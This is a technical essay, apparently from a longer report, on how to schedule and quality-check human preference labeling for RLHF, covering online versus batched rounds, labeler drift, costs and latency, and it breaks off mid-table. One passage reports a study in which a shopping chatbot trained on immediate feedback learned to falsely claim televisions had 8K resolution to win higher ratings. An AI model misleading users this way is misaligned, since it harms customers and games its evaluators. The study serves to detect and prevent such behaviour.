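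Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting model to one trained only on the earlier labels, but it was also trained on about 20% more labels and with better settings. Bai and colleagues therefore ran a controlled experiment with two models trained to be helpful. The first learned from about 44,000 comparisons of answers from early models. The second learned from the same total number, with about 15,000 each from the early models, models improved by rejection sampling, and the weekly updated policies. All other settings were the same, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the second model.

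This is the best evidence from human labelers that a fixed number of labels is more useful when some of them are on newer models' answers. But the two models also trained on different prompts, because each model's prompts came from its own comparisons. The experiment also doesn't show that the updates had to be weekly, since three large batches could have produced much the same mixture of labels.

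### Efficient Exploration at Scale

The largest comparison of schedules is the March 2026 study by Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They trained a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model on 200,000 prompts about writing, coding, mathematics and other subjects, with one choice between two answers per prompt. A reward model based on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices simulated these choices. It scored both answers, used the Bradley–Terry model to convert the scores into each answer's probability of winning, and picked the winner at random according to those probabilities.

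They compared four methods:

| Method | Rounds for 200,000 choices | Model that writes the answers | Pair sent for a choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | 1 | Starting model | Random |
| Periodic | about 8 | Model retrained after every 25,600 choices | Random |
| Online | 3,125 | Current model | Random two of 16 answers |
| Information-directed | 3,125 | Current model | The two of 16 answers whose comparison is most uncertain |

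The online method repeats these steps:

1. The policy writes 16 answers to each of 64 prompts, and the simulator compares two answers per prompt.
2. The 64 choices update the reward model.
3. The policy learns from the labeled pairs, and also from the highest- and lowest-scoring of the 16 answers to each prompt.
4. The policy writes 16 answers to each of another 64 prompts and learns from two pairs per prompt, which only the reward model judges.

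When the policy learns from a pair, it changes the probability of answer $Y$, compared with $Y'$, according to

$$\left(P(Y \text{ beats } Y') - \tfrac{1}{2} + \epsilon\right)\nabla \log \pi(Y).$$

$P$ is the reward model's prediction, and $\nabla\log\pi(Y)$ is the change in parameters that makes $Y$ more likely. Each pair is used in both orders, so both answers get an update. A KL penalty keeps the policy close to a moving average of its own recent versions.

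Asghari and colleagues call the small positive number $\epsilon$ an affirmative nudge. Suppose the reward model gives the story about compound interest a 73% chance of beating the formula. Without the nudge, the story's update has a weight of +0.23 and the formula's has a weight of −0.23. A nudge of 0.02 changes the weights to +0.25 and −0.21.

Without this nudge, online training improved the policy for a while and then made it much worse. Stopping before the collapse or lowering the learning rate gave a weaker final model than the nudge did. Lowering the probability of rejected answers can raise the probability of text the policy would never normally write, and the nudge may counteract this by slightly favoring the answers the policy did write.

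The information-directed method also estimates the reward model's uncertainty, using an ensemble of 100 small networks that adds less than 5% to the number of parameters. Each network has a trained part and a fixed random part, which helps keep the networks' predictions different where labels are scarce. The 16 answers to a prompt form 120 possible pairs, and the method picks the pair whose predicted probabilities have the highest variance across the networks. Like mutual information, this variance is higher for pairs on which the networks disagree than for pairs they all consider even.

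For example, one prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The method's first choice was to compare "positive" with "Neutral". The pair with the lowest variance was "Positive" and "Positive sentiment", and a preference between them would reveal almost nothing.

Asghari and colleagues found that the information-directed method matched the offline method's performance with fewer than 20,000 choices, while the offline method used 200,000. They compared the methods by the average probability, across 1,000 new prompts, that the simulator preferred the trained model's answer to the starting model's.

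### What produced the tenfold gain

The two methods in this result differ in update frequency, choice of pairs and training recipe. The other two methods partly separate the effects of these differences.

The offline and periodic methods train their models in the same way. The periodic method restarts both the reward model and the policy from their original parameters in every round, so it differs from the offline method mainly in which model wrote the answers. It did much better, which is good evidence that eight rounds are better than one. But this comparison can't explain the result at 20,000 choices, because the periodic method is still collecting its first batch and is identical to the offline method. The information-directed method has completed about 312 rounds by then.

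Moving from periodic to online collection changes the training method as well as how often labels arrive. The online method uses the nudge, keeps training the same models instead of restarting them, and learns from extreme answers as well as random ones. Counting both orders of each pair, its policy trains on eight pairs per label, compared with two in the offline method. The offline method could have used some of these improvements too, so its results may understate what a single batch can achieve.

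When Asghari and colleagues updated the policy frequently but directly from the choices, without a reward model, it did only somewhat better than the offline method. This result and the collapse without the nudge suggest that a developer who shortens the rounds but keeps an unsuitable training method may gain little.

The comparison between the online and information-directed methods best isolates the effect of exploration, because both update after every 64 choices in nearly the same way. The information-directed method has a larger final layer in its reward model, but that layer didn't help the other methods, so the method's additional gain probably comes from choosing better pairs.

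This kind of selection doesn't always help. Christiano and colleagues chose clips on which three reward models disagreed, and in some tasks this worked worse than random choice. Oh and colleagues also found no consistent benefit for language models, but they selected for large differences in reward, not disagreement. Asghari and colleagues' larger ensemble may estimate uncertainty better, and updating it every 64 choices prevents it from selecting thousands of comparisons that address the same uncertainty. A developer who collects labels in weekly batches of 5,000 wouldn't have this protection.

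The simulator also made the experiment easier than a real labeling project. It answered immediately, whereas 312 rounds with human labelers at one round a day would take more than ten months, and 3,125 rounds would take eight and a half years. Its choices exactly followed the Bradley–Terry model, which the learner also used. Because the same simulator scored the finished models, the tests couldn't reveal answers that it scored highly but people would dislike.

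The study's much larger figure, a 1,000-fold gain, is an extrapolation. For each method, Asghari and colleagues fitted the win rate after $n$ choices with the curve

$$w(n) = 1-\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b},$$

and projected that a million choices with their method would match a billion with the offline one. A billion is 5,000 times the largest number they tested. The projection is also very sensitive to the exponents $b$. If the two methods match at 20,000 and 200,000 choices, a 1,000-fold gain at a million requires the information-directed method's exponent to be about 2.2 times the offline method's. If it were only 1.7 times as large, the gain would be about 150-fold.

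### From one round to many

A developer who can't run hundreds of rounds needs to know how well a few work. *BPO* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested this by dividing about 10,000 labels from a reward model into different numbers of rounds and using them to train a two-billion-parameter Gemma model with a version of DPO. The table shows how often the same reward model preferred the trained model's answers to reference answers, averaged over three runs.

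| Rounds | Reddit summaries | Helpful answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.0% | 82.2% |
| 2 | 80.2% | 89.1% |
| One per training step | 89.5% | 93.5% |

The second round provided 47% of the total gain on summaries and 61% on helpful answers. Bandit theory also predicts a large benefit from the second round, even with a fixed set of answers.

The rounds weren't the only difference, because Xu and colleagues also replaced DPO's reference, normally the starting model, in every round with the model that had written the latest answers. Ordinary DPO with new labels at every step and a fixed reference reached 77.2% on summaries, below their two-round version, and 90.6% on helpful answers, slightly above it. Part of the gain therefore comes from the updated reference, which lets the policy move further from its starting point. A developer who adds a round should probably try updating the reference too.

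In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO and varied how many training steps passed before they replaced the copy of the model that wrote the answers with the latest version. A program checked the answers to mathematics problems, and a reward model scored the chat answers.

| Steps between replacements | Accuracy on mathematics problems | Win rate on a chat benchmark judged by GPT-4o |
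|---|---|---|
| Never replaced | 53.7% | 39.4% |
| 100 | 58.9% | unstable in early tests |
| 10 | 57.2% | 61.1% |
| 5 | not tested | 58.5% |
| 1 | 58.7% | 62.8% |

Updating the answers made a large difference, but doing so at every step was hardly better than doing so every ten steps. The versions with updates differed by at most a few points, with standard errors of one to two points. Chat training lasted 1,500 steps, so updating every ten steps still means 150 rounds, or almost three years at one round a week. With an interval of 100 steps, chat training was unstable under the settings used, perhaps because the model went through its 1,000 prompts about three times before it wrote new answers. The experiment supports short intervals between updates, but it doesn't show whether five or ten rounds would be enough.

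In *LIONs*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of one additional round of labels. They first trained a small Gemma model on 10,000 pairs from existing datasets, then on another 10,000 pairs of the model's own answers. The second round raised its score on a chat benchmark from 12.7 to 14.6, almost as high as the 14.9 reached with 100,000 existing pairs. More consistent labels might explain part of the advantage, because one reward model judged all the new pairs, while the existing pairs had a mixture of human and GPT-4 labels on answers from many different models. The new pairs did not improve results on a set of knowledge and reasoning tests.

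*D2PO* (2024) also reports that DPO with offline labels, even with much more data, did much worse than methods that collected labels during training. The paper's method uses new labels to keep a reward model up to date, then uses that model to label many more of the policy's answers. In three of the settings tested, this made better use of the new labels than training the policy on them alone. Asghari and colleagues' online method gets more out of each label in a similar way.

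How much the extra rounds help may depend on the number of labels. *How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (2026) compared online and offline DPO for a model that predicts protein structures, with 100, 500 or 1,000 evaluations for each method. Scores from 0 to 1 measured how closely a predicted structure matched a target. With 100 evaluations, the two methods were about equal. With 1,000, online DPO reached 0.71, but offline DPO stayed between 0.55 and 0.57 however many evaluations it had. The comparison covered a single protein, so it provides little evidence about language models. But the pattern makes sense for them too, because a few labels may not change a model enough for its new answers to differ much from the old ones.

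### Changing the questions but not the answers

In most of these experiments, more rounds also gave the learner newer answers to compare. Zhao and Jun tested the value of adaptive questions separately, using answers and human labels from an existing Anthropic dataset. Each method chose 50 pairs of answers at a time, received their labels and updated a reward model. The results are averages over 50 runs.

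A D-optimal design, which chose pairs without using the labels, did well at first but improved little toward the end. A method that chose the pairs for which the reward model's predictions were least certain started slowly but later caught up with Zhao and Jun's method, which did best overall. A developer could therefore plan the first comparisons in advance and use labels to choose later ones without losing much. The experiments measured how well a reward model predicts choices, so they leave out the benefit of labels on a new policy's answers.

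### When more rounds add bias

Repeated rounds can also increase the effect of a judge's bias. In Lanchantin and colleagues' chat experiments, answers generally grew longer during online training because the reward model gave longer answers higher scores. They had to correct for length when choosing which version of the trained model to keep.

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, found a similar problem with style and tone. They started with 10,000 labeled pairs and then ran four rounds. In each round, models judged answers to 5,000 new prompts. GPT-4o identified the features that best explained each preference, such as clarity or vividness. With the usual methods, the mix of features moved further from the original preferences in every round. Kim and colleagues reduced this drift by assigning features to each new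 prompt so that the overall mix stayed the same.

Human labelers could notice that answers have become too long or too uniform, which a fixed reward model can't do. But if most of them slightly prefer longer answers, each round can still make the answers longer. A developer who adds rounds should therefore set aside some prompts and an early version of the model, and ask a separate group of labelers whether the latest answers to those prompts are better than the early model's.

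## Catching bad labels before they are used

The main argument for slower batches is that they leave time to check the labels. A developer who trains on each label as soon as it arrives can't check it first, and the policy may have already learned from a mistake by the time anyone notices it.

### What OpenAI's online system missed

In the 2019 online experiments by Ziegler and colleagues, the vendor, Scale AI, had a few trusted labelers answer a large set of questions and kept the questions on which they agreed. It mixed these questions into its freelancers' work as tests and removed people who did badly on them. But by the time a worker failed the tests, some of their labels could already have been used to train the reward model. Label quality also slipped during long runs, and often nobody noticed until the run was over.

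The test items also became less useful over time. They used answers from the starting model, so at first labelers couldn't distinguish them from ordinary questions. As the policy changed, its answers began to look different from those in the tests, and a labeler could in principle recognize the tests and be careful only with those. A developer who works in batches can make new test items from the latest policy's answers before each batch.

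Test items probably couldn't have caught the most serious failure. The instructions told labelers to penalize inaccurate summaries but didn't mention copying. Checking whether a summary copies its source is much quicker than checking whether a paraphrase is true, and some labelers seem to have relied on this shortcut. The trained models copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Ziegler and colleagues say they failed to detect and penalize the copying because online collection made quality control harder.

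Comparing labelers with one another wouldn't necessarily have revealed the shortcut either. When choosing the best of four Reddit summaries, two labelers agreed 46% of the time, a labeler and a researcher 38%, and two researchers 61%. Random choices would agree 25% of the time. The gap between 46% and 38% could be chance, but a habit that labelers shared and researchers didn't would also produce it. To find such a habit, researchers have to read the labels themselves, which is easier when they have a finished batch.

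The extra time for checking was one reason Ziegler and colleagues decided to switch to batches, which they called the "right middle ground". In OpenAI's next summarization project, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues sent out large batches and retrained on all the labels collected so far (*Learning to summarize from human feedback*, 2020). They also trained the labelers, answered their questions in a shared chat room, gave them regular feedback and kept measuring how often labelers agreed with researchers. Labelers now agreed with researchers on 77% of choices between two summaries, slightly more often than researchers agreed with each other (73%). However, OpenAI introduced the batches and the closer contact together, so the improvement may have come mostly from the contact.

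### How many bad labels get through

Suppose 5% of tasks are test items, and a careless labeler fails half of them, as someone guessing between two answers would. If the vendor removes labelers after three failures, the number of tasks this labeler completes first is on average

$$\frac{3}{0.05 \times 0.5} = 120.$$

About 114 of these are real comparisons. A developer with a continuous stream has already trained on them, but one still holding the batch can discard them.

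One careless labeler hardly matters among 60,000 labels, but several can do damage at the start of a project. If 10 of 40 new labelers are guessing, about a quarter of the first 4,560 labels are random. When careful labelers would prefer one answer 88% of the time, that answer gets only 79% of the combined labels, and the reward model learns a score difference of 1.3 instead of 2.

More frequent tests would expose careless labelers sooner. If 20% of tasks were tests, the third failure would come after about 30 tasks, 24 of them real. But the developer would pay for one test for every four useful labels.

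Holding a batch until it has been checked isn't enough to catch guessers if each labeler does only a small part of it. In a batch of 5,000 tasks divided among 50 people, each person gets 100 tasks, including five tests. A guesser has a 50% chance of failing at least three of the five. Removing anyone who fails two or more would catch 81% of guessers, but also about 2% of careful labelers, if careful labelers fail one test in 20. Dividing the same work among fewer people would give each person more tests and make guessers easier to identify.

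### Quarantine, refitting and a stop button

A developer with a continuous stream can also hold back each label until the person who gave it has completed, say, another 120 tasks without being removed. Under the three-failure rule, this would catch nearly four-fifths of a guesser's labels. With 50 labelers, however, it would delay each label by about 6,000 questions, compared with an average of about 2,500 in a batch of 5,000. Waiting for 40 tasks would reduce the delay to 2,000 questions but catch only a third of the bad labels. It may be best to hold back only new workers' labels and use those from workers with a good record right away.

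The developer can also remove bad labels afterward and refit the reward model. Ziegler and colleagues' periodic refits started from scratch, so deleting a worker's labels would have removed their direct influence from the next reward model. But the policy would already have learned from the old model's scores. To undo that, the developer has to return to a saved copy of the policy and repeat the training, which is probably worthwhile only if many labels were bad.

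Continuous collection can even reveal some failures sooner. In one of Ziegler and colleagues' experiments, a programming error reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. Labelers had instructions to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished. They suggest letting any labeler stop a run, as Toyota's workers can stop an assembly line by pulling a cord. This safeguard works only if labelers see the policy's answers during training, and with batches they wouldn't see them until the next round.

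### Calibration between batches

The time between batches lets labelers and developers agree on what a good answer is. Lambert describes the first weeks of a vendor contract as a calibration period, from which developers expect to discard more of the data. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) describes a project in which three annotators first labeled the sentiment of 65 Setswana tweets in two rounds and discussed their disagreements in between.

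A break is also a good time to change the guidelines. If a developer changes them in the middle of a stream, some labelers will follow the new rules immediately and others days later, so labels from that period mix two standards. Changing them between batches at least keeps the old and new labels separate. Nie and colleagues say Meta's new labels didn't conflict with the old ones because its guidelines had changed little.

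### Fatigue and drift

Annotators can become less consistent after calibration. In the Setswana project, agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch of 500 tweets to 0.60 in the seventh, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Two of the three annotators increasingly gave long runs of the same label, which suggests that they were paying less attention. They also worked faster as the project went on, but speed didn't predict disagreement on individual tweets, and agreement fell most sharply after their speed had leveled off. A developer who rejects labels just for being fast may therefore discard good ones.

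The best predictor of agreement was the time between the first and last annotator's label on the same tweet. Agreement was 0.98 when all three labeled a tweet within one minute and 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues therefore recommend a fixed period for completing each batch. However, the gaps were longest in the later batches, when the student annotators also had exams and deadlines. Annotators who label the same tweet within a minute may also be sitting together and discussing it, which would make their agreement weak evidence that the label is right. The finding is still a reason to avoid long delays within a batch. The last batch had the lowest agreement and an average gap of more than 20 days.

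Accuracy can also fall within a single session. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) found nine people in a large image-labeling project whose accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points between the first and second halves of their sessions. All nine had passed the project's attention checks. Nine is a small number for such a large project, so the finding shows only that the checks can miss fatigue. The paper also cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning.

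Sometimes an annotator's standard shifts between sessions rather than within one. For *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a common phrasing in research papers, two annotators marked examples they found annoying. On hidden repeats, one gave the same label as before in 61 of 80 cases and the other in 67. One of them marked 5.6% of one group of items as annoying in the first batch and 10% in the second, labeled on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch. A developer can detect such jumps by repeating some questions from the last batch in the next one.

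Comparisons are less sensitive than ratings to a general change in strictness, because it affects both answers in a pair. When Ziegler and colleagues tried ratings from 1 to 10, the scores drifted as labelers got used to the changing policy's answers, which was one of their reasons for preferring comparisons. But comparisons don't protect against every change in labelers. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that stressful working conditions could shift many labelers' preferences in the same direction. Checks based on agreement wouldn't catch such a shift because the labelers would still agree. The paper proposes ways to test this hypothesis but doesn't measure the effect.

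### When inconsistency is not carelessness

Even careful people don't always repeat their choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared answers to their own past ChatGPT questions, so they were well placed to judge. Ten of them judged 75 pairs again three days later and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. They did so 74% of the time when they had first called an answer much better, and 59% when they had called it slightly better. A developer who treats every changed choice as a failed test would remove many honest labelers.

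Removing inconsistent annotators can also change the average label. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined ratings from 0 to 100 in two public datasets. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In the second dataset, which contains ratings of how harmful requests are, two ratings by the same person for different wordings of the same request were more than 15 points apart 29% of the time. The less consistent half of the annotators rated requests as 13 points less harmful on average. Excluding highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests.

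Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, psychological and other traits hardly predicted who would be inconsistent, so a developer can't easily screen for inconsistency when hiring. The developer can measure it by repeating questions within a batch, then hold the batch while checking how excluding inconsistent people would change the results. It remains unknown whether excluding them produces a better reward model.

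Disagreement between people is even weaker evidence of bad work. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found conflicting preferences on 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in another. More than three-quarters of the disagreements they examined involved factors such as the length or complexity of the answers, or ambiguous prompts. Test items should therefore be pairs where one answer is clearly better. On other pairs, excluding people who disagree with the majority may only remove a less common preference, not bad work.

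### One label or three

Asking several people to label the same pair can also catch errors, and it is easier in a batch that can wait for the slowest labeler. But it is expensive. If any two labelers agree 73% of the time, three will be unanimous on about 60% of pairs, so a developer who keeps only unanimous pairs pays for about five labels per usable pair.

Nie and colleagues tested whether this is worthwhile for Meta's chat characters. Three annotators judged each pair of responses, and Meta trained reward models on different selections of the labels. The table shows how often the reward model that scores each response separately predicted which response was preferred.

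| Labels used for training | Accuracy on one random label per pair | Accuracy on unanimous pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None of these labels | 59.0% | 66.8% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 59.0% | 70.9% |
| All three labels, including conflicting ones | 58.9% | 70.6% |
| One random label per pair | 60.2% | 71.0% |

One label per pair worked as well for training as three, at a third of the labeling cost, but the extra labels mattered much more for testing. Training seemed to have achieved almost nothing when measured on single labels, but showed a gain of about four points on pairs where all three labels agreed. A developer could therefore buy one label per pair for most of a batch and three per pair for a small test set. Nie and colleagues caution that their task was to judge how engaging a response was, and that factual tasks may need stricter agreement. For its image feature, Meta kept only labels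 with high agreement.

### Judging after the outcome

Even a careful, consistent labeler can give a misleading label when an answer's faults appear only later. A shopper may be pleased with a chatbot's advice on buying a television and discover that it was bad only when the television arrives. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether feedback improves when evaluators learn the outcome before judging the answer.

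Researchers trained chatbots to advise on shopping, restaurants and university courses, with 11,000 preference pairs for each task. A larger language model played the customer, decided what to buy and chose the better of two conversations. It made this choice either right after the conversations or after seeing a simulated outcome, such as whether the product met the customer's needs. With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while the real benefit to the customer fell. One chatbot learned to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when they didn't.

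Liang and colleagues then tested two of the shopping chatbots with 200 people. Each participant had a requirement, such as 8K resolution. They asked a chatbot about three products, decided whether to buy one, and rated the service from 1 to 5. After buyers learned whether their product met the requirement, everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return the product. The utility score was −1 for an unsuitable product, 0 for no purchase and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product.

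| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returns | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots scored equally well on the first rating. People could tell that one of them had misled its customers only after seeing the outcome. Even a thorough check of the first ratings for carelessness would not have found this.

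The evaluators benefited from additional information, which a simulation can supply in seconds, so the experiment doesn't show that waiting itself improves judgment. The training labels also came from a language model, and in the test with people, each product either met a stated requirement or didn't. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that simple simulations may not be enough when consequences unfold over many stages. In those cases, a developer could wait for the real outcome, such as how a semester's course turned out, but by then the policy might no longer give the advice the student was judging.

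## The cost of a round and the choice of a schedule

Another round lets a developer catch bad labels and collect judgments on newer answers, but it also takes money and time beyond what the labeling itself requires. How many rounds are worth paying for depends on the price of labeling a comparison, the fixed cost of a round, and the number of labels that extra rounds save.

### Buying labels by contract

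A vendor contract often sets much of the schedule before labeling begins. Lambert describes a typical smaller contract, worth about \$500,000, under which the vendor delivers labels every week for six weeks, with larger deliveries toward the end. The developer expects to throw out a larger share of the early batches than of the later ones, and hopes that the labels are visibly improving the model by the fourth or fifth week.

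Batch dates are hard to move because vendors plan their labelers' time weeks or months ahead. Developers have to book labelers for coding or mathematical reasoning weeks in advance. A developer who realizes that a later model would give better answers to compare can't always postpone the next batch. Vendors also favor large or well-known customers, so a new customer may have to wait. According to Lambert, some vendors have delivered what they promised only after the customer threatened legal or financial action.

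The developer therefore needs working training and evaluation tools before the first delivery. Otherwise, the labels go stale while engineers build the tools, and the vendor learns too late what to improve. Inexperienced teams sometimes reach the last weeks with a model they don't trust and have to keep collecting labels on its answers. Lambert thinks millions of dollars' worth of such data probably never contribute to a final model.

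Vendors often discount the first batches, but a discount is a poor reason to make them large. If the developer has to discard half of a batch bought at a 40% discount, each usable label costs 20% more than full price.

### The price of a comparison

Lambert puts the price of one human preference in 2026 at \$1 or more, and sometimes above \$10. At \$5 each, a \$500,000 contract buys 100,000 comparisons.

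Lower estimates usually cover less. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, divide the crowdworker costs of a 2022 project by the number of samples it produced and get \$1.30 to \$1.55 per sample, which covers only the workers' pay. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a large collection of preference data, estimates \$0.10 to \$0.70 per pair, but some of its authors labeled pairs without pay. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a label cost about eight cents. Those labelers classified TikTok comments for hate speech, which is much quicker than comparing two long answers.

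Comparisons cost more when they require expertise. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers \$400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters advertise \$400 an hour for attorneys. VnExpress' *World’s youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts* gives \$21 an hour for a large project run by Mercor, which recruits people to train AI. If each comparison takes five minutes, the lawyer earns \$33 per comparison and the other worker \$1.75, before the vendor adds its charges. Legal questions probably take longer than five minutes.

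The time a comparison takes is a poor predictor of when a batch will be ready. In the project behind *Skywork-Reward-V2*, each pair took between ten seconds and five minutes, but fewer than 20 annotators completed about 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week. Even if every pair had taken five minutes, 3,000 pairs would have taken 19 annotators only about 13 hours each. At 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week, 50,000 comparisons take between 17 and 25 weeks.

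### What a round costs besides labels

After each batch, the developer has to check the labels, retrain the reward model and the policy, and test whether the new policy has become worse at anything. Engineers then put the new policy on servers that labelers can use. For conversations with several turns, the policy has to answer in real time, because the labeler's choice determines how the conversation continues. The developer may also revise the guidelines, write new test items and give labelers time to practice. There are few public figures on how much time and money these steps take, and Lambert calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of RLHF.

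The cost of idle labelers is easier to estimate. If 40 people earn \$21 an hour and wait two eight-hour days for a new model, their pay comes to \$13,440. A developer who doesn't pay for the wait shifts the cost to the labelers, some of whom will find other work. Their replacements need training and calibration.

Labelers have reason not to wait when a project pauses. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese article about professionals who train AI, describes a contractor who had worked on a Mercor project for two days when it suddenly paused. A few days later, a supervisor announced that it was over. Futurism's *Short Changed* reports that Mercor also abruptly ended Musen, which paid \$21 an hour. The project, done for Meta, had about 5,000 labelers at its peak, and they had expected it to last until at least 2026. Mercor then offered them work at \$16 an hour, according to VnExpress. Both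 projects were cancelled rather than paused between rounds, but a labeler can't easily tell the difference while waiting.

### A simple cost model

An illustrative model shows how these costs affect the number of rounds. Suppose a developer would need $n$ labels to reach a certain quality with continuous updates, and $n(1+a/M)$ labels with $M$ rounds. The constant $a$ measures how much batching wastes, so a single round requires $1+a$ times as many labels as continuous updates. If each comparison costs $c$ and each round adds a fixed cost $F$, the total is

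$$C(M) = c\,n\left(1+\frac{a}{M}\right) + F M.$$

More rounds reduce the first term and increase the second. The total is lowest when

$$M = \sqrt{\frac{c\,n\,a}{F}}.$$

At this point, the developer spends as much on the rounds themselves as on the extra labels that batching makes necessary.

With 50,000 labels, a waste constant of 2, a price of \$5 per comparison and a cost of \$20,000 per round, the best number of rounds is five. The developer buys 70,000 labels for \$350,000 and spends \$100,000 on rounds, for a total of \$450,000. A single round would require 150,000 labels and cost \$770,000, while twenty rounds would require only 55,000 labels but cost \$675,000. The total changes little near five rounds. Four or six rounds would cost at most \$455,000, and ten would cost \$500,000.

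The table shows the best whole number of rounds and the total cost for other values, with the same price and the same 50,000 labels.

| Waste constant *a* | \$5,000 per round | \$20,000 per round | \$80,000 per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 rounds, \$300,000 | 3 rounds, \$352,000 | 1 round, \$455,000 |
| 2 | 10 rounds, \$350,000 | 5 rounds, \$450,000 | 3 rounds, \$657,000 |
| 8 | 20 rounds, \$450,000 | 10 rounds, \$650,000 | 5 rounds, \$1,050,000 |

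The best number of rounds roughly halves if each round costs four times as much, and roughly doubles if batching is four times as wasteful. A higher price per label raises it in the same way as more waste does. With the middle values for the other quantities, two rounds are best at \$0.50 per comparison and 16 at \$50. For the same number of labels, developers who pay specialists therefore have more reason to update often than those who pay generalists.

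The waste constant is the hardest number to estimate. When Ziegler and colleagues trained models to write in a certain style, online collection was no better than a single batch, which suggests that the constant is near zero and one round is enough. The tenfold saving in Google DeepMind's simulated experiment would imply a constant of about 9 and, at these prices, about 11 rounds. But part of that saving came from a better training method, so 9 is probably too high.

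The model also assumes that waste is inversely proportional to the number of rounds, as the worst-case loss is in bandit problems with equal batches. If waste were inversely proportional to the square of the number of rounds, four rounds would be best in the main example, at a cost of about \$361,000.

Using several rounds can also save calendar time. If labelers supply 5,000 labels a day and the developer needs two days after each batch, the single round in the example takes 32 days because it requires so many labels. Three rounds take about 23 days, five take 24 and twenty take 51. A single round becomes faster if the vendor can assign far more labelers. At 50,000 labels a day, one round takes five days and five rounds take more than eleven.

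### Waiting for the slowest labeler

These times hold only if labelers work at a steady pace. But a batch is finished only when its slowest task is, and in the crowdsourcing data that Haas and colleagues studied, the slowest tasks took up to about 1,000 times as long as the median one. Slow workers were only part of the problem, since even workers who averaged about a minute sometimes took an hour or more.

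CLAMShell, the labeling system Haas and colleagues built, deals with slow tasks by giving them to more than one worker. Once every task in a batch has a worker, anyone who becomes free gets a copy of an unfinished task. The system uses the first answer to arrive and pays the other workers for their partial work. If each task in a batch of 22 has a one-in-ten chance of taking over an hour, putting two independent workers on every task would lower the chance that the batch takes over an hour from 90% to 20%.

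In tests with 15 live workers, duplicate assignment made labeling 2.5 to 5 times faster and cost up to twice as much. In simulations, it made no difference which open task the system copied, because fast workers soon finished nearly all of them. When workers far outnumbered tasks, however, the system made so many copies that it kept interrupting people before they could finish. Haas and colleagues therefore recommend between 0.75 and 1 worker per task.

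CLAMShell also replaces workers who are slow on average. This made tasks of medium complexity 1.3 times faster and complex ones 1.8 times faster, but hardly helped with simple ones. It also lowered costs by 7% to 16% on the medium and complex tasks, because the system spent less on waiting workers. Together with a pool of workers on call, these methods delivered 500 labels about seven times as fast as posting all the tasks at once on an open marketplace.

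A retainer pool saves the time it takes to find workers. In the data Haas and colleagues studied, the median task waited 36 minutes before anyone accepted it. *Analytic Methods for Optimizing Realtime Crowdsourcing* (Bernstein, Karger and colleagues, 2012) describes pools that pay people about half a cent a minute to stay available while they do other work. These workers typically started within two or three seconds of an alert. When the system recalled them shortly before a task arrived, the median delay fell to half a second. Between 10% and 20% never responded.

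Bernstein and colleagues use queueing theory to choose the size of the pool. Let $\rho$ be the average number of tasks that arrive in the time it takes to recruit one replacement. The chance that a new task finds a pool of $k$ places empty is

$$\frac{\rho^k/k!}{\sum_{i=0}^{k}\rho^i/i!}.$$

If $\rho$ is 0.5, a pool of two is empty for 7.7% of tasks and a pool of three for 1.3%. The third person adds less than half a cent a minute to the cost.

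These remedies matter most to a developer who wants many small rounds. If 40 labelers share 5,000 comparisons at five minutes each, the batch takes more than ten hours even without delays, and a three-hour delay on one comparison matters only if it comes near the end. If the same labelers share only 40 comparisons, the batch should take five minutes, but the same delay extends it to about three hours.

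The measured gains also come from short tasks with a correct answer, such as recognizing a digit. With preferences, using the first answer gives more influence to fast labelers, who may rely on shortcuts such as choosing the longer answer. A developer could instead let everyone finish and keep all the labels. Paying half a cent a minute, or 30 cents an hour, would also not be enough to keep a lawyer on call.

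A developer can also avoid idle time by giving labelers other work. When CLAMShell had fewer specially selected questions than workers, it gave the remaining workers random ones. The mixture reached a given accuracy 1.2 to 1.7 times as fast as selected questions alone. A developer could likewise send labelers random comparisons while the next model is in training. The comparisons would be between the old model's answers, but they would still be useful for measuring how well the reward model predicts labelers' choices between those answers.

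### Equal, growing and overlapping batches

Batch sizes matter as well as the number of rounds. The table compares three schedules for 63,000 labels in six rounds, assuming that labelers complete 2,100 a day and that the developer needs two days to process each batch. In the overlapping schedule, labelers start on the next batch immediately.

| Schedule | Batch sizes | Total time | Labels given before the developer has processed the first batch | Average number of answers missing when choosing a question |
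|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 10,500 each | 42 days | 10,500 | 5,250 |
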